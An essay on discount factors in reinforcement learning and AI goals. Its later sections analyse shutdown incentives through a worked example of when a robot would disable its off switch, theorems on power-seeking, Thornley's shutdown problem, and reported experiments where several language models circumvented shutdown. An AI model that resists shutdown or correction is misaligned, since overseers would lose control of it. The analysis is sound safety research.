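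In the three-state problem, the first action's discounted lead is 2/(1+γ) − c, which approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1. In this limit, the first action is better if c is below 1, and the second is better if c is above 1. At c = 1.5, the second action's lead approaches half a point, which is also its average lead in the table.

Jonsson and Voorneveld show that, under this criterion, postponing a stream by one step does no harm if the agent receives the stream's average reward in the gap. Suppose a stream alternates between a and b, and that inserting a reward of c at the front leaves it equally good. Inserting c twice must then leave it equally good too. The result differs from the original only in its first two rewards, which are c and c instead of a and b. So 2c = a + b, and c is the average.

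In a finite MDP, the limit criterion always has a best policy, because it is the same test as the n = 0 rung of Veinott's ladder, which every Blackwell-optimal policy passes. Jonsson adds a reason to trust the answer. He considers any way of ranking plans that meets five conditions:

- Improving the reward at any step, without reducing any other, makes a plan better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
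- If one plan is better whenever both stop after n steps, for every large enough n, it is at least as good when neither stops.
- Putting the same reward in front of two plans leaves their order unchanged.
- Adding the same stream of rewards to both plans also preserves their order.

He compares policies that fix one action per state. If a ranking meets all five conditions and has a best policy among these, that policy is also best under the limit criterion. Overtaking meets the conditions, so this result applies to it, though it may not have a best policy.

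*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about Jonsson's result, argues that the result may cover every choice a real decision-maker faces, since a person can plausibly be in only finitely many states. The post acknowledges that the rewards have to stay the same, which excludes an agent that revises its view of what is valuable. One reader objected that the criterion depends on the order of the rewards. This is a serious problem when adding up welfare across infinitely many people with no natural order, but an agent's rewards are already ordered in time.

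Outside finite problems, the criterion can fail to rank some pairs of payment streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream that gains a point at step 4 and loses it at step 6, gains one at 12 and loses it at 24, gains one at 48 and loses it at 120, and continues this way at ever longer intervals. As γ approaches 1, the stream's discounted value keeps swinging between about 0.75 and 1, so the criterion can't rank it against a single payment of 0.9 at the first step.

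In the button and cake examples, the limit criterion ranks any two presses by their payments and any two equal divisions of the cake by their total satisfaction. But neither example has a best plan under this criterion, because there is a better plan than each one it ranks. Chichilnisky and colleagues note that neither this criterion nor overtaking handles the cake satisfactorily.

### Comparisons that hold under any discount

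Sometimes a designer can compare two plans without choosing a discount. If one plan's running total of reward is never below the other's, the first plan scores at least as high under every set of weights that never increases and eventually vanishes. Any such set is a mixture of cutoffs, each of which counts all rewards equally up to some step and ignores the rest. The first plan scores at least as high at every cutoff, so it also scores at least as high under the mixture.

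Conversely, a cutoff at step T ranks a plan lower if it is behind at T. Plans that give up something early for a later gain therefore never pass this test. Pressing the button at step 100 is behind pressing it at step 99 for one step, and the go player falls behind at the start of every course of lessons. The test can reassure a designer whose plans happen to agree, but it can't settle the cases that make people want a discount.

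### Infinite totals of different sizes

Another repair replaces the single value "infinity" with many infinite numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. It represents an endless sum by its sequence of running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this sequence represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then exactly 2ω. In the two-state problem, the best policy is worth ω − 1.25 and the lazy one ω − 10, give or take an infinitely small amount, so the best policy is ahead by 8.75 points.

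To decide when two sequences of totals represent the same number, Ord needs a rule for which sets of steps count as "large", called a free ultrafilter. Many such rules exist, nobody can fully specify one, and some sums depend on which is chosen. In the three-state problem, the first action's lead is 2 − c if the odd-numbered steps form a large set and −c if the even-numbered ones do. Ord accepts only comparisons that have the same result under every rule, so for c between 0 and 2 he would leave this comparison open, as the overtaking criterion does.

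He suggests that averaging over the possible rules might remove some of these gaps. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, an informal average gives ¼, which is also the limit of the discounted sums. In the three-state problem, the average would give 1 − c, which again matches the limit criterion. But he finds it hard to define such an average properly and leaves the idea as a possibility.

Ord argues that these numbers undermine a common reason for discounting, because an endless sum no longer has to converge to be usable. This is a good answer to the complaint that infinite totals all look alike, but it doesn't help with the button, whose payments are ordinary finite numbers. For the go player, k courses followed by endless play are worth about (120 − 96 × 0.99^k)ω, so one more course always increases this value.

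### A future that will probably end

Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid infinite totals by allowing for extinction. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare has upper and lower limits, the expected total is finite even though everyone counts equally. The discount is inherent in the sense that later generations get less weight only because they are less likely to exist.

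The chance of ending has to be large enough, however. Suppose the button can break before each step after the first, with probability 1/n² before step n. Its chance of still working at step n is (n+1)/(2n), which falls towards one half but never below it. The expected payment from pressing at step n is

(1 − 1/n) × (n+1)/(2n) = ½ × (1 − 1/n²)

which still rises with every step. The agent has no best plan even though the button might break at any time. A constant chance of breaking, however small, would give it one, because the chance of survival would then fall to zero.

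### What axioms about reward require

Economists' axioms mostly concern streams of consumption. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what rational preferences look like for an agent acting in an uncertain environment. He starts from the four standard axioms of expected utility and adds three. One requires the agent to ignore actions it will never have the chance to take, and another requires its plans for a later choice to match its preferences when it makes that choice.

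The last axiom, horizon continuity, limits how much the distant future can matter, as a discount does. Suppose an agent follows plan A for n steps and then switches to plan B. As n grows, the value of this must approach the value of following A forever. The undiscounted button violates the axiom because waiting n steps and then pressing is worth nearly 1 for large n, while waiting forever is worth 0. Average reward violates it too, because only what happens after the switch affects the average. Pitis calls the axiom a mild version of impatience, so his result doesn't show that rationality alone requires a discount.

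It does show that the discount need not be constant. His axioms allow a different factor for each state and action, and some can exceed 1, as long as later outcomes are discounted in the long run. For example, an agent might alternate between factors of 1.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.6 over each pair of steps.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no constant γ can represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Its designer assigns a value of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path. With one state per path and γ = 0.9, rewards chosen to give the best plans their correct values would give staying on the high path a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, so the middle path would wrongly rank above the high one.

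As with Tessler and Mannor's substitute reward, a designer who already knew the true values could still reproduce the best plan under any γ below 1. The reward for each action would be its true value under the best behavior afterwards, minus γ times the expected true value of the next state. But the scores of other policies may then be in the wrong order, so an agent that never finds the best policy could settle on a worse one while its score rises.

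Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023; first released in 2022) do allow goals with no discount in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They study Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward, and ask what conditions preferences must meet for it to be true. They add a fifth axiom to the same four standard ones, which sets a discount factor from 0 to 1 inclusive for each transition.

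When the factor is 1, the axiom requires an agent to be indifferent about which of two outcomes it delays. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets a good history or a bad one, and one of them must begin with an extra step. The agent doesn't care which one gets the extra step, however much it prefers the good history, whereas an impatient agent would rather delay the bad one.

Bowling and colleagues don't need an infinite total, because their axioms apply to histories of finite length. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good. This comparison covers average reward, since a policy with a higher average eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. But it is a form of overtaking, so it can't rank the two actions in the three-state problem when c is between 0 and 2. The go player's preferences over finite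 histories can satisfy all five axioms with no discount, and there is still no best number of lessons for him to take before he starts to play.

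## Whether the discount belongs in an AI system's values or only in its planning

A designer can put a discount in an AI system's planning or in its goal. A discount in the planning limits how far ahead the system looks, while its goal still counts every year equally. A discount in the goal gives less weight to later reward, however accurately the system predicts it. The two systems may make the same choices at first, but a faster computer would let the first plan further ahead, while the second would still give later reward less weight.

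Suppose an agent has to choose between a project that yields 10 points in 5 years and one that yields 1,000 points in 200 years. An agent with an undiscounted goal that can search only 50 years ahead takes the 10 points, because it never finds the larger reward. If a faster computer lets it search 300 years ahead, it switches to the 1,000. An agent whose goal has a discount factor of 0.95 a year also takes the 10 points, but a faster computer would not change its choice, because it values the 10 points at 7.7 and the distant 1,000 at 0.035. The distant project would have to yield more than about 221,000 points for this agent to choose it.

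Faster hardware can even shorten the second agent's effective horizon. If γ applies to each step and the new computer takes 100 times as many steps a year, the horizon covers a hundredth as much time as before.

### What a discounted goal gives up

An agent that earns one point a year for as long as it survives, and discounts the future by 5% a year (γ = 0.95), values its whole future at 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 points. If it can gain one extra point now by taking a chance p of losing everything, it gives up 20p points on average, so it accepts any risk up to 5%. An agent that counts each of the next million years equally accepts a risk of at most one in a million.

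| Weight on later years | Value of the whole future | Largest risk accepted for one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% discount a year | 20 | 5% |
| 1% discount a year | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% discount a year | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Equal weight for a million years | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The damage is greater if the offer is repeated every year. With a 4% risk of losing everything each time, the agent with the 5% discount always accepts, and its chance of lasting a century is below 2%. It collects about 49 points on average before that happens, while an agent that always refused would collect a million points in a million years. Accepting is still the correct choice by the discounted agent's own goal, because accepting every offer is worth 22.3 discounted points and refusing every offer is worth 20.

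One might expect a growing future to outweigh the discount. Goetz, in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a forum post, argues that it wouldn't, because expansion into space is too slow. Suppose a civilization spreads in all directions at a constant speed and earns reward each year in proportion to the volume it occupies. The volume grows as t³, where t is the number of years, while a 5% discount shrinks the weight as e^(−0.05t). Reward in year t therefore counts for

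t³ × e^(−0.05t)

The volume grows at a rate of 3/t a year, which drops below 5% after year 60. The product peaks there and then collapses.

| Year | Volume (t³) | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 607 |
| 60 | 216,000 | 10,754 |
| 200 | 8 million | 363 |
| 500 | 125 million | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.0000000000002 |

About 99% of the total comes from the first 200 years. A higher power of t would only delay the peak, since an exponential eventually outgrows any polynomial.

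Goetz models the galaxy as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, colonized from the center at the speed of light, with a discount that halves the value of reward every ten years. He writes that everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3% of the total, but by his own formula, 3.3% is the share of the first ten years. His conclusion still holds, because 99% of the value arrives within about 121 years, and reaching the edge of the disc takes 50,000 years. If the colonists think 100 times faster and discount by their own sense of time, the first ten years contain practically all of the value.

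The argument fails if reward can grow exponentially forever at a rate above the discount rate. Even the discounted total is then infinite. Goetz doubts that physics allows such growth.

### Could a capable machine work out its own discount?

Some writers on AI would leave the discount out of the goal because a capable machine can work out for itself how much attention the distant future deserves. The machine might be destroyed before a reward arrives, and its parts wear out. Its forecasts also become less accurate and the effects of its actions less predictable the further ahead it looks. An agent that maximizes expected undiscounted reward already allows for this. If it becomes more durable or better at forecasting, it will look further ahead without any change to its goal. A discount built into the goal would stay fixed and handicap the machine.

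A weak chess program examines only the positions a few moves ahead and judges them with a quick, rough formula. It falls for sacrifices, in which the opponent gives up a piece for a later advantage, and seldom makes good ones itself. It plays as if it preferred a piece now to a win later, although its goal is to win. A stronger program searches deeper, and most of this apparent impatience goes away.

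Their opponents reply that chess can't settle the matter, because a win counts the same after 5 moves as after 50. A chess program's short-sightedness therefore doesn't show whether other goals should have a discount. They also distinguish caring about the future from predicting it. An agent short of computing power can make a rougher estimate of the next century instead of ignoring it. And some problems remain even when the computation is easy. A one-line formula gives the go player's expected income for any future week, but there is still no best number of lessons for him to take.

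A more serious reply is that without a discount, a limited planner may have nothing to approximate. If an ideal planner with unlimited computing power would assign every plan an infinite total, a real planner has no finite score to estimate and can't tell which plan is slightly better by comparing infinities. On this view, the ideal goal itself must include a discount. The other side answers that the agent can maximize reward over T years and let T grow, and that the universe will probably limit T anyway.

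Neither answer is enough on its own. The methods in the previous section can often rank plans whose totals are infinite, but letting T grow means the agent with the button never presses it. Problems like this need some limit, though it could be a tolerance for small losses or an end date instead of a discount.

As with the cooling system, an end date gives the agent no reason to protect anything after it. A 5% discount is hardly better, because it makes everything from year 1,001 onwards worth about 10⁻²¹ points. The agent would therefore accept the destruction of everything in that year for any larger gain.

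Some defenders of discounting argue for putting it in the goal on different grounds: people discount the future. If an AI system is meant to act on human values, they argue, it should learn people's discount rates along with everything else, and revise them if people change. Critics regard this as copying a human weakness. The dispute is about how much weight the system should give to future outcomes, so it isn't settled by the critics' comparison with a weather computer, which nobody would limit to forecasting only as far ahead as a typical person thinks. That comparison shows only that a machine should predict further ahead than people do.

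What people value is also hard to infer from their behavior. Goetz bases the discount on investment returns, which double money roughly every ten years. A commenter on the post points out that an investor who cared only about buying something in the distant future would demand the same returns, since money that arrives earlier has longer to grow. An AI system that inferred values from such choices could easily mistake an instrumental discount for pure time preference.

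One way to separate the reasons for discounting is to change one of them and see whether the discount changes. If people become more patient when their lives become safer, part of their impatience was a response to danger. Any impatience that remained after allowing for risk, growth and poor forecasts would be evidence of pure time preference. The equivalent test for an AI system is to give it more computing power and see whether it plans further ahead.

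A designer who wants some things sooner can also build that preference into the rewards, for example by giving a smaller reward for a parcel that arrives late. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that the environment can represent both a preference for early reward and the risk of delay, which makes a separate discount unnecessary and allows much more complicated preferences about timing. They add that an explicit discount gives whoever controls the agent an easy way to adjust how short-sighted it is. This is convenient for the designer whether or not later reward matters less.

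### Counting the reasons separately

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit makes a similar case about governments, which often reduce all future costs and benefits by a single percentage per year. He argues that this social discount rate combines several legitimate reasons for discounting, which should be judged one at a time, and that lateness itself is not a legitimate reason.

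The most common reason for discounting the future is uncertainty. Suppose a nuclear site might leak radiation in 400 years. Doctors may have found a remedy by then, so a leak may be much less likely to kill anyone. But if people do die, their deaths matter as much as deaths next year. Parfit writes that at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding at 5% actually gives about 285 million, which is still hard to accept. A planner that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability gets the right answer without a discount rate. It also avoids assuming that predictions always become less reliable with distance. For example, it is far more certain that a new roof will need replacing within 60 years than within 10.

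Opportunity cost is the value of what someone could have done with a resource in the meantime. If money earns 5% a year, a government can set aside about $37,700 now to pay $100,000 in compensation in 20 years. That makes a later injury cheaper to compensate, but no less bad for the person injured. If the government won't pay the compensation, opportunity cost is no longer a reason to care less about later injuries. Readers can't see this from the discount rate, which stays the same whether or not anyone gets paid. Opportunity cost also isn't a reason to discount benefits that people can't reinvest, such as enjoying countryside that an airport would destroy.

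People also use a discount rate to keep the present generation from having to sacrifice too much for later ones. Parfit answers that a limit on sacrifice would express this better. Suppose a government can prevent either 1,000 deaths 10 years from now or a million deaths 200 years from now, at the same cost. Both options require the same sacrifice, so the limit gives no reason to prefer the first. But with γ = 0.95 per year, the thousand deaths count as 599 and the million as 35, so a government that discounts would prevent the thousand.

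The best reply is that a single rate is workable. Treating each reason for discounting separately requires a probability, a growth rate and a rule about sacrifice for every decision, and a government comparing hundreds of projects may not have them. A single rate even accounts exactly for a constant yearly risk that would end every project alike. Parfit concedes that the usual arguments might justify a rate as "a crude rule of thumb", though one that would often go wrong.

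The argument that discounting is a useful rule of thumb supports putting it in an AI system's planning more than in its values. A rule of thumb is useful when better calculation is too difficult, and calculation becomes easier as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a designer builds a 5% discount rate into the system's values, with 2% for the yearly risk of a breakdown and 3% for investment returns. If the system later finds a way to cut the risk to 0.1%, an agent that tracked the two components separately would lower its rate to 3.1% and give the distant future more weight. An agent with the fixed 5% rate would keep discounting for the old risk, and it would undervalue the repair that reduced it.

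The reasons economists give for a single discount rate can conflict. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, examines two: the opportunity cost of public money and respect for citizens' own time preferences. These lead to different rates except in special circumstances, so an AI system's designer would still have to choose between them.

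A different defense treats pure time preference as a form of loyalty. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps more about their grandchildren than about remote descendants. Parfit accepts some of this but denies that it justifies a discount rate. He argues that concern should stop falling after a few generations and that special ties don't excuse serious harm. For example, a government that expects fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people shouldn't move the test to another ocean so that the victims are foreigners.

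In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen disputes both objections. Moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, and he suggests that they may have reached this view by neglecting reasons that depend on a person's own relationships. If he is right, some people may be justified in giving the distant future less weight in their values. It doesn't follow that an AI system should do the same, because it may have no such relationships and would need a further reason to adopt the loyalties of the people it serves.

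### How exponential discounting became the standard

Economists first adopted exponential discounting, which uses a constant discount factor, because it was easy to work with. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937, and Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, quote him on the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions. The philosopher Craig Callender adds, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, that Samuelson denied any connection between the model and judgments about welfare. Yet economists came to treat exponential discounting as the rational way to value the future.

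The change followed a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz about time consistency, the property that a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent that lacks this property because it multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, it values 16 points on Tuesday at 8 and 30 points on Wednesday at 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the same two rewards are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

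Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such a reversal. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. After one step, a reward that had weight w(n+1) has weight w(n). If all the weights rise by the same factor, every comparison stays the same, but if two of them rise by different factors, some pair of rewards will reverse order. So w(n)/w(n+1) must be the same for every n, which means that w(n) is proportional to γⁿ.

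Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose weights can also change with age. Such an agent is time-consistent if and only if, at every age, its weights on the remaining steps are its original weights multiplied by a single number. They also show that small departures from this rule cause only small losses, so rounding errors in γ won't make a plan much worse.

Many schedules other than exponential discounting are consistent. An agent can count every reward equally up to a fixed date, or use weights that fall with the date itself, such as Hutter's 1/k². *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends the second kind because it combines consistency with a growing horizon. Equal weight forever is also consistent, since it is exponential discounting with γ = 1. Consistency is therefore no reason for a designer to prefer a 5% discount to none.

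But if a designer keeps the goal undiscounted and limits only the search, a planner that always looks the same number of steps ahead won't be time-consistent, because the end date moves forward with every step. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks two steps ahead in a problem like the button. At each step it plans to wait and collect on the next one, so it never collects anything. An agent with a constant γ below 1 eventually does.

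More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that looked 1,000 steps ahead would always plan to collect at the end of them. Here the discounted goal does better even when the results are judged without discounting. The designer could avoid the problem by making the planner choose a date to collect and keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often use a constant search depth and rarely seem to suffer badly, probably because few strategic games reward endless delay.

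### Does rationality require a constant rate?

Callender doubts that exponential discounting deserves its status even for people. Strotz's result leaves a gap, which he explains with three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy:

- Stationarity: a preference between two rewards, expressed on one date, depends only on the rewards and the time between them.
- Consistency: the preference between two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach.
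- Invariance: the same choice, with the same delays, gets the same answer on any calendar date.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Someone who prefers $100 today to $120 in a week, but also prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, violates stationarity without having changed their mind about anything. Psychologists often find this pattern and treat it as irrational. If the person still chooses the $120 when the year is up, their preferences are consistent over time but not invariant. The same is true of an agent with Hutter's growing horizon, which becomes more patient with age without ever abandoning a plan.

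Most experiments ask people about their preferences on only one date, so they test stationarity but not time consistency. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria that asked participants on two dates. About 43% were time-inconsistent, but only about half of those also violated stationarity.

The usual case against inconsistent preferences is that other people can exploit them. An agent might pay to swap one reward for another and later pay to swap back. Callender replies that this requires someone who knows when the agent's preferences will reverse, and most people never meet one. He adds that people change their minds for good reasons, such as new information or new tastes. An exponential discounter can also be reckless, since someone who halves a reward's value for each day of delay may stick perfectly to a plan that ruins them within a week.

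His reply about exploitation is weaker for software, because an opponent with a copy of the program could run it in advance and find exactly when its preferences reverse. A designer therefore has more reason to want consistent preferences in a program than a person has to want them in themselves. But this isn't a reason to discount, because an undiscounted goal is also consistent.

Callender also questions whether anyone can separate time from what happens in it. People know they age as time passes, so a preference that ignored aging would hardly be human. He suggests treating time the way people treat distance. Someone may prefer to live far from a rubbish dump because of the smell, but nobody describes this as a discount rate per mile. Parfit uses the same comparison to argue against the social discount rate. Callender and Parfit disagree about whether caring about time itself is irrational,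 but both would have a planner consider the particular reasons in each case, and a single built-in γ prevents this.

### Why an agent would keep its discount

If a designer puts a discount in a system's goal by mistake, the system may have no reason to correct it. Miller and Yampolskiy discuss an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's) that can rewrite its own goal. They begin from AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that such a system would usually keep its present goal. It would judge any new goal by the present one, and a future self with different aims would do less to achieve that goal.

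Suppose the agent with γ = 0.95 will have to choose, ten years from now, between 10 points after 5 more years and 1,000 points after 200 more. If it keeps its discount, it will take the 10 points, which are worth 4.6 today. If it removes the discount, it will wait for the 1,000, which are worth 0.02 today. Judged by its present goal, it would lose about 4.6 points by removing the discount. It can see that 1,000 is more than 10, and it may even know that its designer added the discount only for convenience, but neither fact gives it a reason to remove the discount.

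An agent that has an undiscounted goal and uses γ = 0.95 only to save computation reaches the opposite conclusion. It counts switching to the longer horizon as a gain of 990 points, so it switches as soon as it has enough computing power for the extra calculation.

Time-inconsistent agents have a reason to rewrite themselves, since their future selves will otherwise abandon their plans. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent with weights of 1/(1+t) could prevent this by replacing them with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. Its future self would then keep the weights it had on the day of the change. If it did this on Monday, it would wait for the 30 points on Wednesday after all. It would also become more patient over time. On the day of the change, delaying an immediate reward by a day halves its value, but 99 days later the same delay reduces it by only about 1%. Even so,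 the agent is preserving its original preferences and never decides to count all times equally.

Miller and Yampolskiy urge designers to choose time-consistent goals because such goals make a system's behavior easier to predict. But an agent is also least likely to change these goals, so if the designer has chosen the wrong γ, consistency helps preserve the error.

An agent might still accept a new goal as part of a bargain. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent that makes itself dislike giving in to blackmail, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it. An agent that discounts the future should ask for very little in return for a change to its distant goals. If it can earn at most a point a year, everything from year 100 onwards is worth about 0.12 points to it now. It should therefore accept a binding change that removes its discount in year 100 in return for any immediate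 gain worth more than that. The change would have to be binding from the start, because by year 99 the agent would value what it was about to lose at up to 19 points.

All of this assumes that the system uses its discounted goal to judge changes to itself and has some control over whether they happen. While the designer keeps that control, a discount is easy to revise, as when OpenAI raised γ while training its Dota 2 system. Jiang and colleagues use one discount factor for planning and another for scoring the results, which suggests a way to keep the discount easy to revise in a more independent system. The designer can let the system tune the planning factor to its data and computing power, as long as it judges the result by a separate goal that gives later reward its full weight.

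## Whether a short horizon makes an AI system safer

Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent will gather resources or stop people from switching it off, because both help it earn reward later. An agent that heavily discounts later reward gains little from either. On this view, a discount added for convenience is also a safeguard, and a designer who removes it to match their long-run goal loses that protection.

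Suppose a robot earns one point a step until its operators switch it off at step T. It has one chance, right now, to spend 10 steps disabling the off switch. It earns nothing during those steps and a point a step forever afterwards. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1−γ^T)/(1−γ) and disabling it is worth γ^10/(1−γ), so the robot disables it when

γ^10 + γ^T > 1

If the shutdown is 1,000 steps away, a robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 leaves the switch alone and one with γ = 0.999 disables it. The threshold is about 0.9966. Without a discount, the robot would disable the switch whenever it could finish doing so before the shutdown.

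The protection is weaker if the robot can choose when to act. Its best choice is then to wait until 10 steps before the shutdown, when disabling the switch is worthwhile for any γ above about 0.933. A discount therefore discourages preparations that must begin long before they pay off, but it does little to stop last-minute resistance.

The protection also depends on where the designer puts the discount. A discount used only in planning shrinks as the agent gains computing power, while one built into the agent's goal tends to last (see the previous section). The case for keeping the discount out of the goal therefore conflicts with the case for using it as a safeguard.

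### Power as a range of options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many goals would give an agent a reason to stay on. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the best discounted score available from s. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s, leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, because it receives the same random reward at every step. An agent that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Neither figure here depends on γ.

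Turner and colleagues determine what "most" goals favor by shuffling which state gets which reward in a reward function and counting how many of the shuffled versions make each action best. One of their theorems holds for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. It requires that the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the same timing, which is a symmetry few environments have. When this condition is met, at least as many shuffles favor the first action as favor the second.

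A second theorem needs much less symmetry but covers only agents that maximize average reward. Rewards collected along the way don't affect the long-run average, so only the states where an agent can end up matter. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, while staying on leads to many possible end states, so most ways of shuffling rewards among states favor avoiding shutdown.

An example shows how a discount affects this result. An agent can either shut down or walk through a corridor of 100 rooms and then stay in the best of nine other rooms. Each room, and the shutdown state, gives a random reward between 0 and 1 per step. On average, the corridor gives 0.5 per step and the best of the nine rooms gives 0.9, so with a discount factor of γ, the chance that shutting down is the better choice is 0.5 − 0.4 × γ^100.

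| γ | Chance that shutting down is better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 35% |
| 0.999 | 14% |
| 1 (average reward) | 10% |

A heavy discount makes the agent ignore the nine rooms, but it doesn't make shutdown attractive. For half of the possible goals, the agent still does better by staying on, because of the first few rooms. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the related point that short-sighted agents might tend to gather short-term power, while far-sighted ones gather long-term power.

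Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their proofs cover only agents that act optimally in finite problems and can see the full state. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so a real system's goal isn't chosen at random.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replace random goals with goals that fit an agent's training. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal, and assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, but can't return to any state it saw in training.

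The argument starts with a goal that favors shutdown and swaps the shutdown reward with the reward for another state that the agent can keep revisiting. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training equally well. In the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to the other state is more than 1, the swapped goal favors staying on. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals avoid shutdown.

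The discount affects n. If the agent reaches a state 100 steps after it could have shut down, and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ^100/(1−γ), which is more than 1 only when γ is above about 0.967. Raising γ therefore allows more distant states to qualify. If γ is so low that no state qualifies, the theorem makes no prediction about whether the agent will accept shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He gives the example of a person who has learned not to steal, who will leave an unattended albino snake alone even if they have never seen one before. He argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so their training constrains what they do in new ones.

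Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions what Turner and colleagues' counting shows. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a capable agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states predicts behavior poorly.

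These objections weaken the theorems as predictions about real systems. But if an agent's goal does conflict with shutdown, a higher γ still gives more weight to the future reward it would lose.

### What a patient agent will pay

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) concludes that "patience trades off against shutdownability". A shutdownable agent is one that people can switch off when they want to. One of his theorems shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control whether someone presses its shutdown button.

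He gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It can find 50 facts on the first step or 101 on the second, and a useful agent should choose the 101. If the agent is indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries, it must also prefer finding nothing and then 101 facts over finding 50 facts and then shutting down. It will therefore give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown on the next step.

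With a discount factor γ, the agent would give up at most 101γ facts, or about 50 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The discount factor makes a larger difference when reward continues. An agent that expects a point on every later step would give up at most γ/(1−γ) points to avoid shutting down on the next step. That limit is 9 points at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, and there is no limit without a discount.

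The theorem covers agents that can compare any two outcomes and whose preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it achieves its goal at each step and about when it shuts down. Such an agent may accept a loss to have someone press the shutdown button if it expects the future to be worse than shutting down.

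Thorstad replies that Thornley's results leave out what an agent learns when people ask it to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want would take that evidence into account. This is a good reply for agents that care about people's wishes, but safeguards such as a discount are mainly for agents that might not.

Experiments suggest that a system doesn't need a long horizon to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers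 at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. The models had only a few problems left, so they would still have had a reason to continue under a discount that left those problems most of their value.

### Neutrality about how long to run

A designer can also try to remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown without shortening its horizon. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. In some worlds, the agent could press a button that delayed its shutdown. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for being equally likely to choose a short run or a long one.

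Such an agent can plan patiently within a run, because it has no preference between runs of different lengths. But it may miss good opportunities. If it can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, it will choose each run half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent will collect 100. Thorstad points out that this loss can be arbitrarily large. A discount would also discourage the agent from extending its run, but it would make the agent neglect coins that come late in the run.

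### Planners that could pass their tests

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments should control long-term planning agents. They write that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not its developers trained it by reinforcement learning. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger if the agent is sufficiently capable.

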